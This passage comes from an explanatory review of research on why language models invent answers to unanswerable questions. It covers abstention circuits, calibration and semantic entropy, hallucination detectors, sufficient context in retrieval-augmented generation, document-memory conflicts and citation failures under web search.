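Nguyen and colleagues then removed each group of components and counted how many of 1,500 held-out questions switched categories. The figures are averages over the ten models.

| Group removed | Abstaining → answering | Answering → abstaining | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% | −0.03 |
| Answer-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% | −0.17 |

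The first row appears to match what the labels predict because of two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, in which 53% and 45% of the questions switched to answering. Across the other eight models, about 9% of the questions switched in each direction, so the switches almost cancel out.

In the second row, removing the components that supposedly promote answers unexpectedly produced *more* answers in every model except Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components maintain the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, which collapses without them. The drop in AUROC supports this, since removing the same number of random components lowered AUROC by only 0.07. One would also expect this from how the labels are defined.

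But a collapsed distinction does not explain why the models answered instead of abstaining. The way the margin is defined may be part of the reason. Only 17 tokens in the whole vocabulary count as abstaining, so a model damaged badly enough to produce an arbitrary first word would nearly always be counted as answering.

The researchers also amplified each group by multiplying its outputs. At moderate strength, the components did roughly what their labels suggest:

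| Group amplified, up to 3 times | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Answer-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |

This is the best evidence that the groups influence the decision in the stated directions. Amplifying the abstention-promoting group is less encouraging as a remedy, because it prevented unsupported answers on about 10% of the unanswerable questions but caused false abstentions on about 10% more of the answerable ones. Lowering the threshold for abstention would involve the same kind of tradeoff.

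Amplifying the answer-promoting components to between 10 and 1,000 times their normal strength almost eliminated false abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting components over the same range left many unsupported answers. Nguyen and colleagues reason that a component amplified this much outweighs everything else in the running total, so the test shows what it can do alone. They conclude that the abstention-promoting components are too weak to guarantee abstention.

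The 17-token list also makes this doubtful. In Qwen 3.5 4B, tripling the strength of the abstention-promoting components cut the share of unanswerable questions answered from 38% to 15%, but at ten times normal strength the share was back at 37%. Since tripling was enough to change most of those decisions, the rise at ten times may only mean that the activations had become too distorted to produce one of the 17 tokens.

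### Do the two accounts fit together?

The accounts address different kinds of unanswerable questions. The recognition account concerns facts a model may have stored about a name. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research, classifies Anthropic's circuit as relating to the model's knowledge and treats ambiguous questions separately. For ambiguous questions, it describes other work in which changing certain neurons made a model ask for clarification instead of answering. Questions with a missing passage may need yet another explanation.

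The commit-abstain account does cover missing context, since two of its three datasets supply passages, but it shows little about what its components respond to. For example, an MLP in layer 19 of Llama 3.2 3B contributed +8.3 to the margin on a question about monitoring multiple sclerosis, more than the whole margin of +7.9. The account doesn't show whether that MLP was responding to a familiar topic, the yes-or-no form of the question, or something else.

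The accounts also seem to disagree about what comes first. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, abstention is the default and recognition has to suppress it, whereas in the ten open models, the lean towards answering builds up first and abstention comes late. Both accounts could be right, because developers train models differently. Both could even be true of the same model, because the margin measures only what each component adds directly to the final scores. A "can't answer" feature in a middle layer that worked by influencing later components would not show up. Neither team tested the other's mechanism, so the order remains unsettled.

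No experiment described here tested whether the accounts can be combined. If they can, a familiar name in the whaling passage, such as the Bald Eagle Protection Act, might suppress abstention in the middle layers and leave the later components with a signal too weak to act on. Lindsey and colleagues asked about people without giving the model a passage, while Nguyen and colleagues used passages but did not look for features that recognise names.

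The evidence also comes from a narrow set of models. Claude 3.5 Haiku is about two years old and has several successors. The open models are small, although Nguyen and colleagues also found a circuit in two models with 27 and 35 billion weights. Their paper dates from September 2026, so other groups have had little time to check it. The recognition account has more support because similar features appear in Gemma, Llama and Claude, but only the question about Karpathy supports its explanation of hallucinations that nobody induced.

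## Can measures of confidence catch an invented answer?

A developer may be able to catch invented answers without understanding the circuits that produce them. If a model is less confident when it invents something than when it recalls a fact, a program could measure confidence and withhold answers that score low. This helps with many factual questions but much less with unanswerable ones, because a model can give the same invented answer every time someone asks.

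### What calibration measures

Suppose a model answers 100 answerable questions and states its confidence in each reply as a percentage. The table groups the replies by confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 20 | 25% | 5 (25%) | 0 points |
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 8 (40%) | 10 points |
| 60–80% | 20 | 70% | 11 (55%) | 15 points |
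| Above 80% | 40 | 95% | 28 (70%) | 25 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

ECE = (20 × 0 + 20 × 10 + 20 × 15 + 40 × 25) / 100 = 15 percentage points

This model is overconfident in the calibration sense. Its average confidence is 67%, but only 52% of its answers are right.

A low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful. A model that attached 52% to every answer would have an ECE of zero here, but its confidence wouldn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score penalizes both this fault and miscalibration. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. If every answer in the table has its band's average confidence, the model's Brier score is 0.25, the same as for the model that always attaches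 52%, because its overconfidence cancels out the benefit of tending to give right answers higher confidence.

A developer could also fix the calibration without catching any more errors. Replacing 95% with 70% would make confidence match accuracy in the top band, but the 12 wrong answers there would still have the same confidence score as the 28 right ones.

Suppose the test also includes 20 unanswerable questions, and the model answers each with 95% confidence. The top band then has 60 answers, of which 28 (47%) are right, and the ECE rises from 15 points to 28. A test with only the original 100 questions would not measure this overconfidence.

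### Where the confidence figure comes from

The measure of confidence that takes the least extra computation is the probability the model gives to the words of its answer, which it computes anyway. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) uses the probability of the first token that belongs to the answer, skipping openers such as "The" and "answer", and also the gap between the two most probable tokens. If a model is about to name the designer of the Brooklyn Bridge and gives "John" a probability of 0.6 and "Washington" 0.3, the gap is 0.3. If the other 0.4 were scattered over dozens of names, the gap would be nearly 0.6, which better reflects that no other name is nearly as probable as "John".

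Token probabilities measure confidence in a wording, though. A model that is equally likely to begin its answer with "John" or "Roebling" gives each a low probability, even if it would name the same man either way.

Another approach is to have the model assess itself. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) describe two ways to do this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. For P(True), they show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true, and measure the probability it gives to "True". For P(IK), short for "I know", they train the model to estimate from the question alone whether it will answer correctly. P(IK) seems better suited to the whaling treaty example, because the model doesn't have to propose a name first. But P(IK) learns from questions with recorded answers to estimate the model's own ignorance, and this may not carry over to questions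 that the passage leaves open.

A user can also ask the model how sure it is. Simhi and colleagues, citing earlier studies, say these self-reports are often unreliable. Preference training may make them worse, because the reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* favoured replies with high confidence scores.

### Grouping ten answers by meaning

Semantic entropy avoids the problem of wording by comparing whole answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) applied it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It works as follows:

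1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. An entailment model compares the answers, and those that imply each other go into one group.
3. The program calculates how widely the answers spread over the groups.

If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all groups. Suppose a model gives these ten answers when someone asks who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, with no passage:

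| Group | Wordings | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Roebling | "John Roebling" (3), "It was John A. Roebling" (2), "John Augustus Roebling" (1) | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Washington Roebling, his son | "Washington Roebling" (3) | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Gustave Eiffel | "Gustave Eiffel" (1) | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The total is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Counting each wording separately would give 1.50, so the grouping removes disagreement that was only about how to write Roebling's name.

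Published versions of the formula differ, so raw entropies from different papers can't be compared. The version that Simhi and colleagues print averages −ln p over the groups without weighting them by size, which would give 1.34 for these shares.

Entropy is well suited to detecting arbitrary guesses. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which is the highest entropy three answers can have. But high entropy doesn't always mean a model is guessing. Ten replies to "Name a novel by George Orwell" could name several different books and all be right.

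### What post-training does to calibration

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to produce a weak form of calibration. Post-training can undo it. The best-known evidence is a pair of histograms in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Confidence closely matched accuracy before post-training but not after. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and multiple choice is a special case because the model only has to spread its probability over a few letters.

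*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the finding to open-ended questions. It measures confidence by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. By this measure, pretrained models were well calibrated on question answering without being trained for it. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration, as did having the model reason step by step.

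The paper's explanation predicts that a pretrained model will be calibrated when it can easily predict, before writing anything, how its answers would be distributed over the possible meanings. This is easy when the answer is a capital city. It is hard for a long calculation, because the final answer depends on steps the model has not written yet. That would explain the effect of reasoning. Pretraining teaches a model to match the spread of answers in a body of text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards replies that score well.

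Simhi and colleagues saw a similar change in Mistral 7B. About 20% of the pretrained model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9. Part of this change could come from higher probabilities for all answers, right or wrong, which a developer could offset with a higher threshold. But a threshold chosen for the pretrained model would let through far more errors from the instruction-tuned one.

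### When every sample agrees on the invention

Suppose a model answers the question about the 1937 whaling treaty ten times and names the Bald Eagle Protection Act each time. All ten answers fall into one group, so the entropy is 0, just as it would be for a fact the model had learned thoroughly. Different readers and systems often made the same plausible mistake on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, which gives some reason to expect such agreement, though it does not show how much one model's repeated answers would vary.

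The difficulty is easier to see if the chance of a right answer is split in two:

P(answer is right) = P(question has an answer) × P(answer is right, if there is one)

Agreement between samples mostly reflects the second factor, which is how strongly the model prefers one candidate over the others. The passage about conservation contains few phrases that could name a treaty, so that factor might be 0.95. If the chance that the passage names the treaty at all is 0.1, the product of the two factors is about 0.1. A developer who measured only agreement would see 0.95. Wen and colleagues score answerability and confidence separately, which avoids this mistake if both scores are sound.

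Entropy is also 0 when all ten replies say that the passage doesn't name the treaty, because they agree with each other. An entropy of 0 can therefore result from a known fact, a consistent invention or a consistent abstention.

Nguyen and colleagues tested several detectors on the ten models and three datasets they had used to study the commit-abstain circuit. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, and each detector had to distinguish them from the answerable ones. For semantic entropy, each model generated ten replies of up to 64 tokens. The averages below are calculated from the published scores for each model.

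| Detector | What it relies on | Mean AUROC | Range over ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSIDE | Agreement between the activations of ten replies | 0.51 | 0.41–0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | Agreement in meaning between ten replies | 0.53 | 0.42–0.60 |
| MERA | Probes trained to estimate the model's error | 0.63 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Multi-LLM | Feedback from other models on the answer | 0.67 | 0.54–0.76 |
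| HaloScope | A pattern in activations, plus a trained classifier | 0.71 | 0.63–0.79 |
| Random components | Classifier trained on parts outside the circuit | 0.76 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Commit-abstain margin | The model's scores for its first word | 0.78 | 0.69–0.85 |
| HaMI | Classifier trained on the activations of a reply | 0.84 | 0.75–0.92 |
| Circuit classifier | Classifier trained on the circuit's components | 0.86 | 0.81–0.91 |

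Semantic entropy was hardly better than guessing, which would classify 50% of the questions correctly. With a threshold set on the training questions, it classified 62% correctly on SQuAD 2.0, 53% on Known-Unknown Questions and 50% on MuSiQue. It did best on SQuAD, the source of the treaty question, so even there, invented answers can't usually be perfectly consistent.

The most successful classifiers read activations, but much of their advantage probably came from training on labelled examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, taken from the same three datasets. Even a classifier that read randomly chosen components scored 0.76. INSIDE also reads activations, but it did no better than semantic entropy, which, like INSIDE, looks for disagreement between samples.

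The comparison is also somewhat unfair to semantic entropy, which is meant to find wrong answers, because the labels here mark whether each question is answerable. A model that abstains in all ten replies to an unanswerable question has behaved well, but its low entropy would class the question as answerable. This may explain why some scores fell below 0.5. Qwen 3.5 9B, which leaned towards answering on few of the unanswerable questions, had an AUROC of 0.46. Measuring how well semantic entropy catches invented answers would require leaving out the questions on which the model abstained.

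The trained classifiers need access to the model's activations, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. They also partly learn patterns specific to the training dataset. The circuit classifier was right on 92% of the Known-Unknown Questions, on average, but on SelfAware, which wasn't used in training, it was right on between 73% and 80%, depending on the model. However, it works before the model starts to reply, while semantic entropy needs ten full replies.

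### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Models also make consistent mistakes on answerable questions. Simhi and colleagues looked for cases where a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty even though it can produce the right one. They tested Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion weights on trivia questions and Google search queries, without providing any passage.

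They first kept the questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts. Then they put harmless-looking text in front of each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a test, and the text contains spelling mistakes and the advice that guessing is better than leaving a blank. The model then got some of the questions wrong.

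To decide which wrong answers counted as certain, they chose the threshold t that minimised this sum:

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (right answers with certainty below t)

They set the threshold using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. With the natural mix, in which wrong answers are rare, the threshold would have been lower and more errors would have counted as certain. Even so, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold, depending on the model, the data and the measure. Certainty on wrong answers was as high for Gemma 2 27B as for Gemma 2 9B, and sometimes slightly higher.

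These errors were not random. Of the trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered wrongly with certainty after at least one of the two texts, 27% got a certain wrong answer after both. For random selections of the same size from its wrong answers, the overlap was about 4%. Some questions are evidently prone to confident error, though nearly three-quarters of the questions counted here produced one with only one of the texts.

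By definition, a filter based on certainty misses every error above its threshold, so the useful finding is how many such errors there were. Of the filters that Simhi and colleagues tried, the one that measured the diversity of sampled answers missed the most errors, which fits its poor performance on unanswerable questions.

Here, "know" means only that the model answers reliably when asked plainly. A preamble about a struggling student changes what the model computes, and the Alice and Bob version openly encourages guessing, so the model might answer wrongly partly because it is imitating Bob.

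### Matching the wording to the confidence

A model can be uncertain and still write as if it were sure. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) measures this as the gap between the model's confidence in a claim and the decisiveness of its wording. In the Brooklyn Bridge example, six of the ten answers named John Roebling, so we can take the model's confidence in that answer to be 0.6. The decisiveness scores here are only illustrative.

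| Reply | Decisiveness | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| "John Roebling designed it." | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| "I think it was John Roebling, but I'm not certain." | 0.6 | 0 |
| "I really have no idea. John Roebling, perhaps?" | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The measure penalises both too much and too little hedging. Yona and colleagues tested a range of post-trained models on factual questions and found that the models' wording reflected their confidence poorly.

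Better prompts can help a model's wording match its confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports improving this match by up to 61%, and human raters preferred the revised replies 83% of the time. The paper treats this separately from the match between confidence and accuracy, for which it uses ECE and the Brier score. A model's wording could reflect its confidence perfectly even when that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

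The wording of an answer to the treaty question can be completely faithful to the model's confidence even when the answer is completely unfaithful to the passage. If all ten samples name the Bald Eagle Protection Act, the confidence is 1.0, and a flat statement that this was the treaty has a gap of 0 between wording and confidence.

Readers encounter a uniform tone in the chatbots they use. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. One of its five criteria, transparency, included whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty. Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A question whose answer depends on whether the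 asker lives in Scotland or England is underspecified in the same way as the dog owner's, and these chatbots answered without mentioning that the answer depends on location.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news article about the study, lists some of the errors. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. In early August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had crossed the Channel in small boats in the first half of the year. It had subtracted July's arrivals from the total up to 1 August, which left 1 August in the count. Asked which year England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won.

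Comparing answers from different days would have exposed the football error, but not an answer that is out of date in the same way every day. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, told reporters that the real problem is that answers come in the same confident tone whether they are right, out of date or about something that hasn't happened yet. That is his own judgment of the replies, since the published criteria don't include a numerical measure of tone like the one Yona and colleagues use.

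The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, found much the same behaviour in a larger test, described in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. The institute used more than 22,000 prompts about matters such as taxes and benefits. The chatbots rarely admitted that they didn't know something and tried to answer every query. The article also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which warns that people follow wrong advice from automated systems partly because they overlook signs of error. Some users might therefore miss a hedge even if the model gave one.

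### How much does overconfidence explain?

"Overconfidence" is a useful explanation when a model's answers vary but its wording hides the variation, as is common with factual questions. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tried removed many errors of this kind. The uncertainty behind those errors could be measured, even though the ordinary replies did not show it. This suggests that a model should hedge or abstain when its answers vary.

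Calling a model overconfident is less informative when the model repeats the same mistake every time. The term then means only that the model's confidence was higher than its accuracy, which is true of any wrong answer with a probability near 1. It doesn't explain why the probability was so high. The cause may be a familiar name or a preamble that encourages guessing.

Slobodkin and colleagues use the word in a behavioural sense, to mean answering when the model should abstain. In that sense, it doesn't explain why the model answers.

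It is not clear how often models give varying invented answers to an unanswerable question and how often they repeat the same one. The near-chance results for semantic entropy suggest that the answers vary for relatively few of these questions, but consistent abstentions may have lowered those scores. Making the model less confident in general is a poor remedy for repeated inventions, because it would also suppress correct answers held with the same confidence. The model has to check whether the evidence contains an answer, and how strongly it prefers one candidate to another is a weak indicator of that.

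## Why do models go beyond the documents they are given?

Developers often try to prevent invented answers by giving the model evidence to use. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program selects the passages that best match the question, and the model answers with those passages in its prompt. The search may miss the right document or return passages on the right subject that don't contain the answer. Even if the search finds the right passage, the model may ignore it or add information that isn't in it.

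*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the second problem with a question about the "404" error on web pages. The premise is that the error is named after a room 404, and the question is which famous laboratory the room was in. According to one passage, the room was at CERN, the European physics laboratory. According to another, a 404 error can come from a mistyped address or a deleted page. The second passage is relevant, so a search could easily return it, but it doesn't include the name of a laboratory.

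### How much context is enough?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the difference between these passages. A context is sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. A plausible answer must be of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born. It doesn't have to be true, so the CERN passage would be sufficient even if the story about room 404 were a legend.

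The definition allows several steps of reasoning but not guesses. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. The context becomes sufficient if it also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country he lives in, because Texas also has a Paris. Adding that he took a weekend train trip from Paris to Marseille would settle it.

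An entailment scorer needs an answer to check against the source. Judging sufficiency requires only the question and the context, so a system can do it before the model replies.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as an automatic rater and compared its ratings with human labels on 115 examples. It was right 93% of the time when the prompt included a worked example and 87% without one. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the context was right 81% of the time, but this check requires knowing the answer. With so few examples, the 93% could be off by about five points either way.

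Joren and colleagues then ran the rater on three datasets. It judged the context sufficient for 77% of questions in FreshQA, where people had chosen the web pages, but for only about 45% in MuSiQue and 44% in HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. The MuSiQue figure is suspicious because they used only its answerable questions, whose contexts are supposed to contain the answers. Either many of those contexts are incomplete or the rater is too strict when an answer takes several steps of reasoning. The 115 test examples don't show which, since none came from MuSiQue or HotPotQA.

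### What models do with too little context

That doubt doesn't apply to the human-labelled examples. People judged the context sufficient in 63 of them and insufficient in 52. The table shows how four now-superseded models responded.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 2% | 14% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
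| GPT-4o | 83% | 5% | 13% | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 11% | 3% | 10% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 3% | 25% | 10% | 56% | 35% |

The models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient context, but still gave many wrong answers. On the larger datasets, Joren and colleagues found that wrong answers to these questions generally outnumbered abstentions, especially when the questions needed several steps.

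Rashtchian and Juan report that adding context leads to more hallucinations. Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. But the first figure appears to cover all the questions, while the second covers only those whose context was insufficient. Those questions may be harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding context.

The fall in abstention is also hard to interpret. Gemini abstained on 100% of questions without context and 18.6% with it. The 100% figure comes from FreshQA, whose answers change over time, so abstaining without documents was reasonable. If the 18.6% figure also comes from FreshQA, most of the fall was desirable, because the rater judged the context sufficient for 77% of FreshQA questions. A model that relied only on its documents would have abstained on about 23%.

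Mistral 7B, a smaller model, was tested on the same questions with and without context. With context, its abstentions on MuSiQue fell from 29.8% to 11.8%, but its wrong answers also fell slightly, from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotPotQA, its wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. Context therefore doesn't always produce more wrong answers. The finding that models often answer when the context isn't sufficient is better supported. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident, which would explain this finding, but it remains a hypothesis.

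### Right answers that the documents don't support

On the three datasets, the leading models answered between 35% and 62% of questions correctly even when the rater judged the context insufficient. Joren and colleagues give several reasons for this. Some questions are easy to guess, such as whether the United States will have a total eclipse this year. Others are ambiguous, and the model happens to choose the intended meaning. Often the model learned the answer in training.

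Sometimes the model combines the context with its own knowledge. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model has to supply the role from memory.

Rater errors also account for some cases. On the human-labelled examples, the same models got 10% to 23% right with insufficient context. Those examples may have been harder, or the rater may often have labelled sufficient contexts as insufficient.

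Except where the rater was wrong, these answers are true, but the context doesn't fully support them. Someone who checked the context for the actress's role would find her name but nothing about the series. Joren and colleagues would still want the model to answer, because they think a model should ideally answer correctly whenever the context and its own knowledge together are enough.

For the same reason, Joren and colleagues don't recommend abstaining whenever the context is insufficient. Their method for selective answering combines the sufficiency verdict with the model's own rating of its answer. It uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

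chance of a wrong answer = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency

Sufficiency is 1 or 0, and the weights a, b and c come from fitting the formula to past answers. Suppose they are 2, −4 and −1, and the system abstains if the chance of a wrong answer is above 30%:

| Confidence | Context | z | Chance of a wrong answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Sufficient | −1.4 | 20% | Answer |
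| 0.6 | Insufficient | −0.4 | 40% | Abstain |
| 0.9 | Insufficient | −1.6 | 17% | Answer |

Adding the sufficiency verdict to confidence, rather than using confidence alone, raised the accuracy of Gemma's answers on HotPotQA by more than 10% when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was over 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the fitted weight on sufficiency was zero, so the verdict had no effect.

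The method learns to predict which answers are wrong rather than which are unsupported by the documents, so it accepts a confident answer from memory, as in the last row of the table. A system that has to be faithful would need to decline that question or label the answer as coming from memory.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

A document can also contain an answer that conflicts with what the model learned in training. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such conflicts by replacing names, dates and numbers in passages. For example, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a sentence about the United States declaring war in 1917. The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War.

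They considered only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and measured how often it kept to the old answer:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substituted one 50% and something else 30%, the ratio is 20/70, or 0.29. The ratio excludes the third group, which was often large.

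The models were versions of T5, an early language model that the researchers fine-tuned to answer questions from passages. When they fine-tuned it on Natural Questions, it rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. When they fine-tuned it on news questions instead, it gave the original answer up to 75% of the time. Larger versions, up to 11 billion weights, had higher memorisation ratios. People found the intended answer in 82% of altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals, so the substitutions were imperfect.

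Three years later, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found in *ClashEval* that chat models often had the opposite problem. They wrote 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news, then altered the answers in the documents by small or large amounts. The table shows how often three of the six models followed the document when either the document or the model's own knowledge was right, but not both.

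| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a right document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |

(The paper's text also gives a "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude Opus, about half the figure in its detailed results.)

The models were less likely to repeat a value from the document when it was far from the answer they gave without the document. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The document gave 30 mg, and GPT-4o's answer without it was 20 mg. When the researchers changed the document to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45. When they changed it to 300 mg, it went back to 20. This tendency protects against absurd errors but not plausible ones, which readers are also less likely to notice. Models also followed the document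 more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own answer.

The two studies used very different models and instructions, so they do not show that models in general became more likely to follow documents. They also have different standards for what the model should do. Longpre and colleagues want "Taiwan", because that is the answer in the passage, while Wu and colleagues count following a false document as a failure. Judged by faithfulness, GPT-4o's 61% would be a success, and Claude Opus would be the less faithful model. A reply such as "The document gives 45 mg, but I believe the maximum is lower" would give the user both the document's figure and the model's own belief.

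FaithEval, which has 4,992 items according to *aiXamine*, follows Longpre and colleagues in requiring answers to come from the document. Bang and colleagues report that models have particular trouble with its counterfactual contexts, such as the passage about magnetic wood, where they often answer from common knowledge instead. Bang and colleagues point out that developers mostly train models to be right about the world, which hurts them when the document contradicts what is true.

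Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, question whether tests of this sort measure hallucination at all, arguing that keeping to a supplied text is largely a matter of following instructions. The objection is strongest for counterfactual contexts, where a model that corrects the passage has invented nothing. It is weaker for unanswerable questions, because a made-up treaty name misleads the user whether or not the model was told to use only the passage.

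A model can also rely too much on its documents when they contain no answer. In a 2022 experiment described in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), Chen and colleagues altered passages so that they no longer supported an answer. The models largely ignored the changes and still gave a possible answer from the passages. Following the documents closely therefore doesn't prevent unsupported answers if the model takes any name of the right type from them.

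### Giving the context more weight

Context-aware decoding makes a model rely more on its context without any retraining. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) gives the rule for choosing each new token y, where x is the question, c is the context and α sets the strength of the adjustment:

new probability of y ∝ p(y | c, x) × [p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)]^α

Both probabilities also depend on the reply so far. The bracket compares how likely a token is with the context and without it, so the rule favours tokens that the context makes more likely. If α is 0, the model generates text as usual.

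Take the passage that wrongly dates the opening of the Brooklyn Bridge to 1893. Suppose the model leans towards the true date, 1883, and each year is a single token. With α set to 1:

| Token | With the passage | Without it | Ratio | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.89 |
| 1883 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.11 |

The model now answers "1893", which is faithful to the passage but false. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) reports that a later method of this kind also handled such conflicts well on questions built like those of Longpre and colleagues.

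The rule does much less when the passage doesn't contain the answer. If the question is who designed the bridge, such a passage is unlikely to change the probability of any name much. "John" might have a probability of 0.6 both with and without the passage. The ratio is then 1, and it stays 1 however large α is, so the model still answers from memory.

The rule could even make an invented answer more likely. A model is unlikely to mention the Bald Eagle Protection Act when someone asks about a whaling treaty, unless it has just read a passage that names the Act. If the passage raises the probability of that answer from 0.01 to 0.5, the ratio is 50. The rule would also boost "The passage does not say" if the passage had already made that reply more likely, but the formula doesn't check whether the passage answers the question. In a related criticism, Huang and colleagues' survey notes that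 such methods often can't adapt to how much attention the context deserves.

### Web search finds real sources but not always support

Many chatbots can now search the web, which gives them far more documents than any fixed collection. Fan and colleagues tested how much this helps in conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions, and a separate language model writes two follow-ups to each. The model being tested has to cite a source for every factual claim, except in the programming conversations.

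A judge model then looks up the sources and reads the relevant parts, including PDFs where it can. A claim fails if the reference doesn't exist or has the wrong details, or if the source doesn't support what the model attributes to it. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA but described the test as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper says the answers should not change over time.

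Search roughly halved the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5, from 60.0% to 30.2%, and lowered that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. It didn't help everywhere. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it, and Claude's on programming went from 25.7% to 29.0%. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately:

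| Model | Failed references, without → with search | Unsupported content, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the failed references. It removed 65% of Claude's unsupported content and only 30% of GPT-5.2's. In percentage points, unsupported content fell by more than failed references did for both models, because it was so common to begin with. With search, nearly all the references were sound, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims still weren't supported by the sources it cited.

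One reason is that a search result can show that a paper exists without showing its contents. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. The model then has only a title and perhaps a short extract, and fills in the rest. GPT-5.2 cited the papers themselves more often than Claude, which relied more on encyclopedias, and this may explain part of the difference between them.

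The judge may have missed some support, since it read at most about 1,500 words of evidence for each claim. On a sample of just over 120 claims, its judgments about content matched people's 88% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Errors on that scale can't explain a failure rate of 52%. Newer versions of both models have since come out.

In a conversation, the model's own replies also become part of its context, so it can later answer from a reference it made up. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later in the conversation.

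### Searching for an answer that doesn't exist

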